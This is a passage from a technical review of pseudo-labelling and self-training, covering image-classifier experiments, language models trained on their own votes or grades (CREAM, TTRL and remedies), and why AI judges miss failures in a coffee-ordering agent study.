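Their basic version had no confidence threshold. They trained a 13-layer network on the labelled images for ten epochs (passes through the data), then used its probabilities as soft labels for all the other images and replaced those labels after every epoch. Soft labels alone give weak guidance, so they added a term that rewards the network for concentrating its probability on one class. This term presumably also helps to make tentative wrong guesses more confident. A second term discourages the network from assigning every image to the same class.

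They then tested two remedies. Mixup blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportion. For instance, a blend of 70% cat photo and 30% truck photo is labelled 70% "cat" and 30% "truck", so training pushes the network less towards extreme confidence. The other remedy sets a minimum number of images with true labels in each batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100, a batch would otherwise contain about one true label. The table shows validation error.

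| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 500 labels, basic pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. Networks trained only on the labelled images had a test error of 43.64%, but the comparison is rough because those networks also used dropout and extra image distortions. With the same additions, the full method had a test error of 8.80%.

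Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. For each misclassified image, they averaged the negative logarithms of the ten class probabilities. The average is 2.3 if the network spreads its probability evenly, and about 4.1 if it puts 90% on one class and divides the rest equally. In the basic version, the average rose sharply during training. Mixup lowered it, and with 500 labels, requiring a minimum number of true labels lowered it slightly further.

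How well these remedies work depends on the training settings and the network. Requiring 64 true labels per batch instead of 16 raised the error with 500 labels from 13.68% to 19.40%. A different network, a Wide ResNet, had an error of 29.50% with both remedies, because it failed to learn the true labels properly while fitting the false ones. Adding light dropout and an additional colour distortion reduced this to 10.94%.

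### Rare classes

Most of these benchmarks have equal numbers of examples in each class. *CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) tested FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 5,000 training images and the rarest had 50. A tenth of the images were labelled, including about five from the rarest class.

Recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly, was 98.5% for the most common class and 8.4% for the rarest. Yet precision, the share of its predictions of a class that are right, was 97.7% for the rarest class. In a test set with 1,000 images of each class, these figures mean that the network used the label for the rarest class about 86 times and was right about 84 times. It assigned the other 916 images of that class to other classes.

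When the network labels an example as a rare class, it is nearly always right. But it uses these labels too seldom, and it wrongly assigns most of the missing examples to other classes. This pattern differs from random noise, and Wei and colleagues found it in three other semi-supervised methods.

A threshold adds to the problem when it removes a larger share of rare items than of common ones. Suppose a dataset has 900 common items and 100 rare ones, and 90% of the common items and 20% of the rare ones pass the threshold. The training set then has 810 common items and 20 rare ones, so the rare share falls from 10% to 2.4% in one round.

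The decline doesn't automatically repeat at the same rate, because the classifier scores all 1,000 items again in the next round. The decline gets worse only if training on the lopsided selection lowers the rare items' pass rate further. The example also assumes that the 80 missing rare items drop out. If 40 of them passed as common items instead, the network would train on 40 rare items with the wrong label and 20 with the right one. The errors would make up less than 5% of the items labelled common, so a spot check of that class could easily miss them.

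CReST takes advantage of the high precision on rare classes. After each full round of training, it adds all the pseudo-labels for the rarest class to the labelled set, but only a fraction of those for common classes. With ten classes sorted from most to least common, the fraction kept for class l is

(N₁₁₋ₗ / N₁)^α

where N₁ is the number of labelled examples in the most common class and N₁₁₋ₗ is the number in the class at the mirror-image position in the ranking. The researchers set α to 1/3, so a class a hundred times more common than the rarest keeps about 22% of its pseudo-labels. In one run, this raised recall on the rarest class from 7.2% to 47.9%, and a version that also shifts predictions towards rare classes raised it to 70.8%. Recall on the most common class fell from 98.7% to 97.7% and 93.8% respectively. Adding every pseudo-label, as ordinary self-training does, produced no improvement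 over repeated rounds.

In the invented case, the same rule would keep about 390 of the 810 common items and raise the share of rare items from 2.4% to 4.9%. An α of 1 would raise it to about 18%, well above the true share. In the experiments, an α of 1 also eventually overcorrected, and most of the other classes lost recall.

FlexMatch lowers the threshold itself for classes that the network finds hard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, estimate difficulty by counting how many unlabelled images the network confidently assigns to each class:

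threshold for class c = τ × (confident predictions of c) / (confident predictions of the leading class)

On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, FlexMatch reduced the error from FixMatch's 46.42% to 39.94%. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FixMatch had learned only about half of the classes well after 200,000 training steps and was 56% accurate, while FlexMatch had reached 94%.

It did worse on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers in which some digits are more common than others. With 40 labels, the error rose from 3.81% to 8.19%. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) notes that the method assumes balanced classes and treats a low count as a sign of difficulty. A low count can also mean that the class has few members. If the network in the invented case had learned both classes perfectly, the counts would be 900 and 100, and the rare class's threshold would still fall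 to about 0.11. Any prediction of that class would then pass, including wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues give this as the probable reason for the SVHN result.

Both methods also work only if the rare group has its own label. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, tested a case where it doesn't. They sorted the images of each handwritten digit into 300 clusters by appearance, kept one cluster large and cut each of the others to a single image. The dataset was still balanced across digits, but unusual ways of writing each digit were now very rare. Rebalancing by class cannot help here, because an unusual 7 and an ordinary 7 have the same label.

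This kind of imbalance also caused confirmation bias, as did rare digits and ambiguous ones. Across these conditions, labelling more images at random improved the classifier little and sometimes left it worse than one trained on the labelled images alone. Choosing which images to label, for example those the network was unsure about, worked much better.

### Classes missing from the labels

A new failure type is closer to a class with no labelled examples. Oliver, Odena and colleagues tested this case in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018). They trained classifiers on six kinds of animal from CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those were among the six animals. In the most extreme case none were, because all four classes were vehicles.

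The more the classes in the unlabelled images differed from those in the labelled ones, the less the unlabelled images helped, and with enough mismatch they could make the classifier worse than if it had trained without them. Pseudo-labelling could cause this harm because it can only label a truck as a bird, cat, deer, dog, frog or horse, and Hein's experiments showed that a network can be highly confident about images of things it has never learned. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for this test, so better tuning might have reduced the harm.

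The test measured errors only on the six animals. It shows how an unknown class can interfere with known ones, but the classifier could not learn to recognize trucks. For AI judges, the equivalent would be a new failure that makes training on old failures less reliable. That is a separate problem from the new failure going uncorrected.

Later methods were designed to limit this interference. In *RealMix*, Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli (2019) reported that their method was the only one they tested that beat training on labels alone under significant mismatch. *AuxMix* (2022) describes two other approaches. One uses soft labels for the mismatched images, and the other, DS3L, has a theoretical guarantee that the unlabelled data will not make the result worse than training on labels alone.

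Mismatch does not always cause harm, even without such protection. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled images from ten classes and 100,000 unlabelled ones, some of which show other kinds of objects. With 1,000 of the labels, FixMatch cut the error from about 20% to between 5% and 8%, depending on the type of distortion, so the useful images evidently outweighed the irrelevant ones.

Avoiding harm to known classes does not teach a model the new class. Open-world learning takes on the harder task of sorting unlabelled data into known classes and new ones. ORCA, a method from that field, addresses networks' tendency to learn known classes faster than new ones. This tendency is the closest parallel in image classification to correcting old failures faster than new ones. But the cause is different, because the known classes have true labels and the new ones have none, whereas an AI judge labels both old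 and new failures.

### When self-training corrects its errors

FixMatch's low error rates show that a network can do more than repeat its mistakes. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that, under three conditions, a new network trained on another's pseudo-labels can become more accurate than that network.

The first is expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes, such as shifting or cropping, could turn them into nearly the same input. Expansion means that any small set S of examples from one class has a neighbourhood that is larger than S by some factor c greater than 1:

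P(neighbourhood of S) ≥ c × P(S)

The second condition is that examples from different classes are rarely neighbours. The third is that training penalises the new network for giving neighbours different labels.

Suppose c is 3 and the original network mislabels 10% of the cats. The neighbourhood of those mistakes covers at least 30% of the cats, so at least 20% are correctly labelled cats next to the mistakes. The new network cannot match the pseudo-labels of both groups and also give neighbours the same label. It matches more pseudo-labels by following the larger, correct group, which corrects the mistakes.

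By the same reasoning, errors can survive when every pseudo-label in a cluster of examples is wrong and the cluster has no neighbours outside itself. The cluster's neighbourhood is then no larger than the cluster, so the expansion condition fails and nothing moves the new network towards the right label. The network can learn the wrong label for the whole cluster and still be consistent. A new type of failure could form such a cluster if it looks unlike other failures and the judge misreads it every time. The theory is more encouraging if the new failure resembles a known one and the judge gets some cases right.

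*Self-Training* (2022) summarises another result, which guarantees near-optimal accuracy if there is enough unlabelled data and the initial labeller's error rate is below a fixed constant. This condition also concerns the average error rate, so a labeller could meet it while mislabelling every example in a category that makes up 1% of the data.

The starting point also matters in experiments. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on one labelled image per class. Median accuracy was 78% when those ten images were highly typical of their classes, but the network learned nothing and stayed at 10% when they were outliers.

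In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) studied self-training on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but clearly worse with two. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network corrected very few of its remaining errors. Better pseudo-labels from a separate clustering method helped most when added at the start. Self-training seems to correct errors mainly while the network is still uncertain, and late corrections have to overcome what it has already learned.

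### How far the comparison with AI judges holds

The classifiers in most of these experiments started with a few labelled images and no other knowledge. An AI judge has already learned from a great deal of text and is often more capable than the model it grades. That should make early errors less common, so the results with very few labels probably matter little for judges on ordinary tasks. Oliver and colleagues found that earlier training gave a similar advantage with images. A network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger labelled collection, had an error rate of 12.09% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, compared with 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method. When they removed the ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's, the error rate rose only to 12.91%.

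However, a stronger judge can still misjudge some kinds of behaviour. When a model grades its own outputs, as in DeepSeek-V4, the advantage of a stronger judge disappears and the setup is much closer to pseudo-labelling.

Most judges also stay fixed during training, so they can't grow more certain of their errors as the network in Arazo's experiments did by learning from its own guesses. A reward model trained once on a fixed judge's labels is more like the new network in Wei and Shen's proof, and it might correct some of the judge's scattered errors. That would require similar responses to get similar scores, which standard reward-model training does not explicitly enforce.

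However, reinforcement learning can also make mislabelled cases more common, which doesn't happen with a fixed set of photographs. A policy produces more of whatever earns a high score, so a confident error that affects 1% of responses at first can affect many more later, even if the judge becomes no more confident in it. The full loop that Arazo studied occurs when a model learns from its own verdicts, for example by majority vote.

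The judge's largest advantage over an image classifier is that it can use written rules. If its rubric describes a failure clearly, the judge can grade that failure without labelled examples, whereas a classifier cannot learn a seventh class from a written description. Oliver's result is therefore a poor guide to failures that somebody has anticipated, but it remains relevant to failures that nobody has described. The ordering agent's judge had no heading for safety or for cart errors, so it was in roughly the same position as the classifier that had to classify a truck as an animal.

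Unlike a classifier, which must choose one of its classes, a judge can give a middling score or say that something seems wrong. If developers keep every label, no confidence threshold removes the rare cases, so the fall from 10% to 2.4% applies only to pipelines that filter by confidence. For those pipelines, there is a close parallel in GPT-4o's judgements of whether posts were sexist, where nearly all the most confident ones were about harmless posts.

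CReST can favour rare classes because every pseudo-label identifies a class, but a score of 3 out of 10 doesn't show what was wrong with the response. A new failure is then like the unusual 7 in Gilhuber's experiment, a rare kind of bad response grouped with common ones. A developer could balance good and bad responses perfectly and still have almost no examples of it. To rebalance the data by type of failure, the developer would need the judge to record the fault as well as the score.

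## What happens when language models train on their own verdicts

Image classifiers that learn from their own pseudo-labels can become more confident in their mistakes. Language models can train in a similar way, by grading or voting on their own answers and learning from the results. Experiments on this kind of training mainly test the chain's fourth link, whether uncorrected errors persist and spread, because each round's labels come from a model trained on the previous round's labels. Some also provide evidence about the third link, from label to corrective signal, and partly contradict the conjecture, because an uncertain verdict can produce a stronger training signal than a confident one.

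### One model as author and grader

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to each prompt, grades them, and learns to favour the ones it graded highest. The updated model then does the same with new prompts. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) studied how this process goes wrong over successive rounds in small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The researchers first trained each model on about 3,400 human-written examples. In each of two later rounds, the model wrote five responses per prompt, ranked them, and trained with DPO on the best and the worst. Models this small graded poorly when prompted as judges, so they ranked responses by the reward that DPO implies, which is high if training has made a response more likely.

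On one account, the problem starts when two responses are about equally good. The model must still pick a winner, and a hard label treats that pick as certain. Training on the label then pushes the model further in the direction it already leaned, and the push is strongest when the preference is weakest, because the gradient is the prediction minus the label. If the model's reward gives the winner a 55% chance of being better, the push has a strength of 0.45. If it gives the winner a 95% chance, the strength is only 0.05.

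CREAM softens the labels by checking whether the previous version of the model agrees. Both versions rank the same five responses, which form ten pairs. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by ten. The consistency rate is C = (tau + 1) / 2, the share of pairs on which they agree. With eight agreements, tau is 0.6 and C is 0.8. The loss is then

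C × (loss if the best response wins) + (1 − C) × (loss if the worst response wins)

This is the same as a soft label of C. When C is 0.8, the push on the 55% pair falls to 0.25 and stops once the prediction reaches 80%. However, the algorithm averages C over all prompts, so in any one round it softens every label equally, regardless of how doubtful each one is.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning and mathematics questions.

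| Source of labels | Llama 3, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 2, start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model itself, hard labels | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Model itself, fixed softening | 80.2% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Model itself, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Outside reward model and answer labels | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

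Hard labels barely helped Llama 3 and lowered the weaker Llama 2's score by nine points. Softening every label by a fixed amount, chosen by trying several values, prevented nearly all of that drop. Most of CREAM's benefit for Llama 2 therefore came from the softening itself, while the measured agreement added more for Llama 3.

Two versions of a model can agree and both be wrong. In the last round, successive versions of Llama 3 trained with CREAM agreed on 92% of pairs, but Wang and colleagues found that the rankings were right at most about 70% of the time.

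### Majority votes as rewards

A model can also grade itself by voting. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
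4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the solutions, and the process repeats.

Training on their own verdicts can make language models much better at mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8 points on average over four benchmarks. Some scores fell slightly. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

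Models also became more accurate than their own initial majority vote, which is surprising because the vote was their only source of training labels. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model votes again at each step, so the labels improve as the model does. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so improvements in reasoning from questions where the vote was right may carry over to questions where it was wrong.

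### A popular wrong answer, update by update

Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to one question. Of these, 32 reach the same wrong answer, 24 reach the right answer, and 8 reach other wrong answers. The most common answer becomes the label, so the 32 solutions that reached it receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so those 32 solutions get an advantage of +1 and all the others, including the 24 correct ones, get −1.

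How far an update moves the model depends on the learning rate. For illustration, suppose each update doubles the odds of the popular answer against all the others combined.

| | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers | Advantage, popular answer | Advantage, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| After one update | 66.7% | 25.0% | 8.3% | +0.71 | −1.41 |
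| After two | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| After three | 88.9% | 8.3% | 2.8% | +0.35 | −2.83 |

The model's confidence in its wrong answer, measured by share of votes, has risen from 50% to 89%, though nothing has confirmed that answer. The penalty on each correct solution also grows as correct solutions become rarer (last column). *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a majority vote discards every minority answer, whatever its quality.

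The advantages also bear on the third link, because each winning solution gets a larger push when the most common answer has a smaller share of the votes. Each solution that gives this answer has an advantage of +3.0 if the answer has 10% of the votes, but only +0.65 if it has 70%. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern on AIME. Early in training, the leading answer often had under 10% of the votes and was usually wrong, yet its solutions received the largest advantages, to which the paper attributes premature overconfidence. Summed over the group, the push towards the leading answer is somewhat smaller at 10% than at 70%, because fewer solutions receive it, but it is still far from the near-zero signal that the conjecture predicts for an uncertain verdict.

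Their simplest remedy limits advantages to between −2 and +2. By the same arithmetic, this weakens the push towards any answer with less than 20% of the votes and limits the penalty on solutions with other answers once the leading answer passes 80%.

A wrong label does less harm when the votes are scattered. Suppose the leading wrong answer has 8 votes, the right answer has 4, and the other 52 solutions give other wrong answers. Those 52 correctly earn a reward of 0, so 81% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. In the table's example, only 8 of the first 64 rewards are right. Liu's team and Zuo's team both use this effect, which they call a "lucky hit", to explain why training can succeed with many wrong labels. The effect offers little protection when most of the wrong solutions give the same answer.

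### Errors that more votes make worse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority vote into two parts. One is bias, when the answer the model would give most often over unlimited samples is wrong. The other is sampling variation, when the winner among the samples actually drawn differs from that most frequent answer. For a question with two possible answers, the probability that the vote is wrong is

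U = B + (1 − 2B) × V

B is 1 if the model's most frequent answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the probability that the sampled winner differs from that answer. If the model answers correctly with probability ρ and casts m votes, then

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − 0.5)²)

Suppose 40% of the model's answers are right, so B is 1 and U = 1 − V. With 64 votes, V is at most e^(−1.28), or about 28%, so the vote is wrong at least 72% of the time. The proof assumes an odd number of votes to rule out ties, but 65 votes give nearly the same bound. The bound is loose, and a direct calculation for 65 votes gives an error rate of about 95%, compared with 60% for a single answer.

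More votes make this worse. With 256 votes, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 99%. If 60% of the model's answers are right, the same arithmetic makes the winning answer almost certain to be right. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.

A close vote shows sampling variation, because the result could easily have gone the other way. Bias is harder to detect, because a decisive wrong majority looks exactly like a decisive right one. The researchers conclude that developers generally cannot identify bias without outside supervision, much as Afrin and Shihab proved for calibration in a new domain. Their method therefore addresses only sampling variation, by making updates more cautious on questions where the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations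 of model and benchmark.

### How correct answers disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during training on majority votes. They counted a problem as degraded if the model got it right at least half the time early on and accuracy later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They counted it as learned if accuracy rose from under 15% to at least 50%. They found that 21.6% of problems were degraded and 0.7% were learned. The model could reliably solve another 44.5% at both the start and the end of training.

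The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems were degraded for Llama 3.2 3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.8% for Qwen3 4B, which could already solve most of the problems.

On the problems that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won the majority vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training. This fall is partly due to the researchers selecting problems by their final outcome. The more informative finding is that once the model got worse on a problem, it rarely recovered. The researchers call the early period, when correct answers can still win, the extinction window.

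The size of the loss is less plausible than its direction. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average. If accuracy fell that much on more than half of all problems, the overall score should have dropped by about 34 points before any gains elsewhere, yet it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Gains on the other problems could hardly have made up the difference. The loss and the overall scores may come from different points in training, since the "initial" accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints.

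Lin and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. The flip rate is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. It rises while answers compete for the most votes, then drops as one becomes dominant, before accuracy visibly falls. Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to reduce rewards while the winner is unstable, give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skip many updates on problems where a disputed answer has since become dominant. Compared with ordinary voting, it raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3 4B.

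### The starting conditions for success

Other methods reward a model directly for being confident instead of using a vote, for example when its token probabilities are concentrated on a few options. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and argue that all these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, meaning they strengthen its existing preferences. This raises accuracy if the answers the model is initially confident in tend to be correct, and lowers it otherwise.

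In their experiments, accuracy consistently rose and then fell. The method affected how the model failed, but when it collapsed depended mainly on the starting model. They use the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

Training on a small, specialised set of questions was safer than training on a larger one, and avoided collapse even when the model's initial preferences on those questions were all wrong. This finding applies better to adapting a model to one test, as Zuo's team did, than to open-ended training on a growing supply of questions. The evidence covers tasks with checkable answers, and He and colleagues explicitly leave general self-grading out of their analysis.

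A model trained on its own votes can sharpen its existing answers and still improve on its initial vote. For a question in isolation, voting can only strengthen the most common answer. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one question can change its answers to others.

### Tool checks and weighted votes

If the votes are unreliable, a developer can give more weight to those that pass a check. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second model turned each solution into a short program. If the program's output matched the solution's answer, that solution counted for several votes, five in the best-performing setting.

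In the earlier example, the popular wrong answer had 32 votes and the right one had 24. Suppose 12 of the correct solutions pass the check and 2 of the popular wrong ones do. If each passing solution counts as five votes, the wrong answer has 30 + 10 = 40 votes and the right one has 12 + 60 = 72, so the label changes to the right answer.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each vote by the model's confidence, measured by how concentrated its token probabilities were, averaged over the steps of the solution. The method, SCOPE, also gives different subgroups of solutions their own labels to preserve variety, so its gains do not come from confidence alone. Three studies tested their remedies on the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Each row compares ordinary voting with the remedy.

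| Remedy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool checks (Liao) | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Step-level confidence and subgroups (SCOPE) | 16.5% → 22.5% | 48.9% → 51.2% | 72.6% → 76.9% |
| Limited advantages (Liu) | 15.8% → 19.4% | 48.9% → 50.5% | 73.0% → 77.3% |

On this model, remedies that added no outside evidence did about as well as tool checks. Much of the loss from ordinary voting here may therefore come from unstable early updates, which a developer can reduce without knowing the right answers. However, SCOPE lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH-500 by about a point. Lin and colleagues also found that SCOPE's higher scores on Llama 3.2 3B came from problems the model could already solve, and that SCOPE did not prevent the decline on problems where the model got worse. Weighting votes by confidence can make a correct minority answer win only if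 the model is more confident in the reasoning behind that answer than in the majority's reasoning.

Tool checks made a far larger difference on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The starting model solved 52.1% of them. Voting alone reduced this to 48.6%, while checking solutions with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. This result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that an exact check can help a lot when voting fails.

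The outside information behind the gains came mostly from running the code, not from the second model's knowledge. When Liao and colleagues had the model in training write its own checks, accuracy on AIME was still higher than with ordinary voting for all three models they tried. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 13.3% with voting, 16.9% with self-written checks and 17.1% with the second model's checks. The checks were only about 73% to 75% accurate, and giving extra weight to solutions that passed was more reliable than discarding every solution that failed. A very weak checker made the labels less stable than ordinary voting did.

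A model can sometimes also correct its vote by rereading its own answers. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that this chose better labels than voting did when the votes were divided, by more than five points at best. It added almost nothing when the votes largely agreed. Self-checking therefore helps least when a large majority of votes is wrong, which is also the hardest kind of error to detect. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts positive labels only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels for answers to avoid.

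### New failures and outside judges

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with one correct answer, where a minority answer may be right and worth protecting. A new type of failure, however, is often a minority behaviour that training should penalise. Voting can penalise it even if the model does not recognise the failure. Suppose the coffee agent writes 64 replies to the customer with a dairy allergy, and a program sorts them by whether the agent checks the cart before confirming the order. If the agent checks the cart in 60 replies but not in the other 4, those 4 get an advantage of −3.9, a heavy penalty. If it skips the check in 40, those replies are the majority and voting rewards them.

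The strength of the correction would then depend on how common the failure is, regardless of how familiar it is. Training would strongly correct a rare new failure but spread a common one. Protecting minority answers could also backfire, because TTRL-Guard's small reward for answers with a quarter of the votes would go to a failure that appeared in 16 of the 64 replies.

This assumes that a program can sort replies by behaviour, which is often impractical. Test-time reinforcement learning compares only final answers, so a solution that reaches the most common answer through an invented step receives the full reward. Self-rewarding models grade whole responses and could penalise the invented step, but only if they identify it as a fault. CREAM measured accuracy on questions, so it doesn't show how often these models would identify such faults.

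These experiments show that a model can entrench its own wrong answers and lose correct ones. We can only infer that the same would happen with misconduct the model fails to recognise, because none of the experiments introduced a new kind of failure and followed it through several rounds. The inference seems strongest for pipelines like DeepSeek-V4's, where the model being trained also grades its own open-ended outputs. However, that model grades with a rubric, which gives it guidance that a vote doesn't provide.

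A fixed outside judge breaks part of the loop, because its verdicts do not change when an answer becomes more popular. If such a judge identified the right answer in the earlier example and each update doubled that answer's odds, its share would grow from 37.5% to 54.5%, 70.6% and 82.8% over three updates. But the judge has to be introduced before the right answer becomes too rare. After seven rounds of self-voting, the right answer would make up about 0.6% of solutions and be absent from about two thirds of groups of 64. Even a perfect judge would have nothing to reward in those groups.

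If the outside judge accepts the popular wrong answer, it gives the same rewards as the vote, and the wrong answer becomes more common just as fast, even though the judge never changes.

In CREAM's experiments, Llama 2 ended at 59.4% accuracy with an outside reward model and 40.1% with its own hard labels. That reward model also had access to the correct answers, so the comparison overstates what independent judgment alone would add. For Llama 3, accuracy with the outside reward model fell in the second round and finished below CREAM's. The tool experiments suggest that the source of the evidence matters more than which model does the grading. A model that ran code to check its own solutions gained new information, which an outside judge with the same blind spot would not provide.

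## Which failures AI judges miss, and why

An outside judge can break the self-training loop only for failures it detects. It may miss a failure because the failure is unfamiliar, because the judge lacks a document it needs, because its rubric has no heading for the fault, or because the fault is hard to spot. The conjecture predicts misses when the behaviour is unfamiliar and the judge is unsure. Misses with other causes also weaken the corrective signal, but they can affect old failures as much as new ones, and the judge's confidence may not reveal them.

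### The ordering agent's release gate

In the coffee-ordering study, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent through simulated conversations of five to nine customer messages. An AI judge passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and a separate release gate gave the overall verdict. People then read the full transcripts, including the agent's actions, and recorded a fault as a pattern only if it recurred.

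In one batch, the reviewers confirmed nine patterns, and the automatic system had caught two of them (22%). With so few patterns, the 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing.

Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with the two captures, but their numbering casts doubt on this. The first batch covers conversations 166 to 196. The second covers 166 to 265, and the gate failed none of those. If the overlapping numbers refer to the same conversations, the two captures probably came from a separate log of headings that the judge had marked as failed.

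The gate did not use the judge's grades, so it could hardly have done better than 0 out of 23. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not replied, and passed all 144 in which the agent had replied and the judge had noted a possible fault. Even a perfect judge would not have changed the gate's decisions, so the 0 out of 23 does not show how well the judge detects faults.

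The rubric had gaps of its own. Reviewers confirmed 30 patterns over the whole project:

| Kind of fault | Patterns | Heading in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the cart, quantities or earlier proposals | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Order confirmation and budget limits | 3 | None |
| Recovery, for example after a customer withdraws a request for help | 2 | None |
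| Safety, for example allergens | 2 | None |

Half of the patterns had no heading, so the judge recorded 113 of its 114 notes about confirmation or cart faults under brand voice.

Those notes are also the evidence that the judge usually saw the problem, but Zhang and colleagues did not check them against the transcripts. The judge wrote such notes in 52% of conversations. Two people independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations, and one found a defect of any kind in 19% of them, the other in 11%. Each person missed faults that the other found, so the true rate may be higher. Still, some of the judge's notes were probably false alarms, and a new heading would pass those on too.

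The judge was also better at detecting faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, than faults that required comparing messages. For example, it did worse when "confirm my order" referred to a proposal three messages earlier.

The judge missed some faults because of a missing category or a missing connection, and others because they were hard to detect. Nothing suggests that the faults were unfamiliar to the underlying model, and nobody measured its confidence. The study covers one company's system, which used the judge for evaluation, not training. The simulation deliberately included many situations that depend on earlier messages, so the gate might miss a smaller share of faults with real customers.

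### Correcting a count for missed failures

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct its count of failures. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests. Let π be the true share of defective conversations. Sensitivity, s, is the share of defective conversations that the judge flags, and specificity, c, is the share of sound ones that it passes. The share it flags is then

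p = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10 of 100 conversations and has a sensitivity of 20%. If it never flags a sound conversation, the true rate is 0.10 / 0.20 = 50%. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, the estimate falls to 0.05 / 0.15 = 33%, because about three of the ten flags are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues offer figures like these only as an illustration. They did not measure specificity, and their sensitivity figure is a share of patterns, while this calculation needs a share of conversations.

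When the gate flags nothing, p is 0 and the formula gives zero or less, even though people found 23 defects. An absence of flags can still be informative if the detector is known to work. With a sensitivity of 20%, for example, zero flags in 100 independent conversations would make a defect rate above about 15% unlikely. But a gate that ignores quality has a sensitivity of about zero, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

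The correction can also fail when the judge flags many conversations. Suppose 10 conversations in 100 contain an old fault and another 10 contain a new one. The judge flags 80% of the old faults, none of the new ones and no sound conversations, so it flags 8. A developer who measured sensitivity on old faults would calculate 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%, which is the correct rate for old faults but half the total rate of 20%.

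### Judges that cannot see the source

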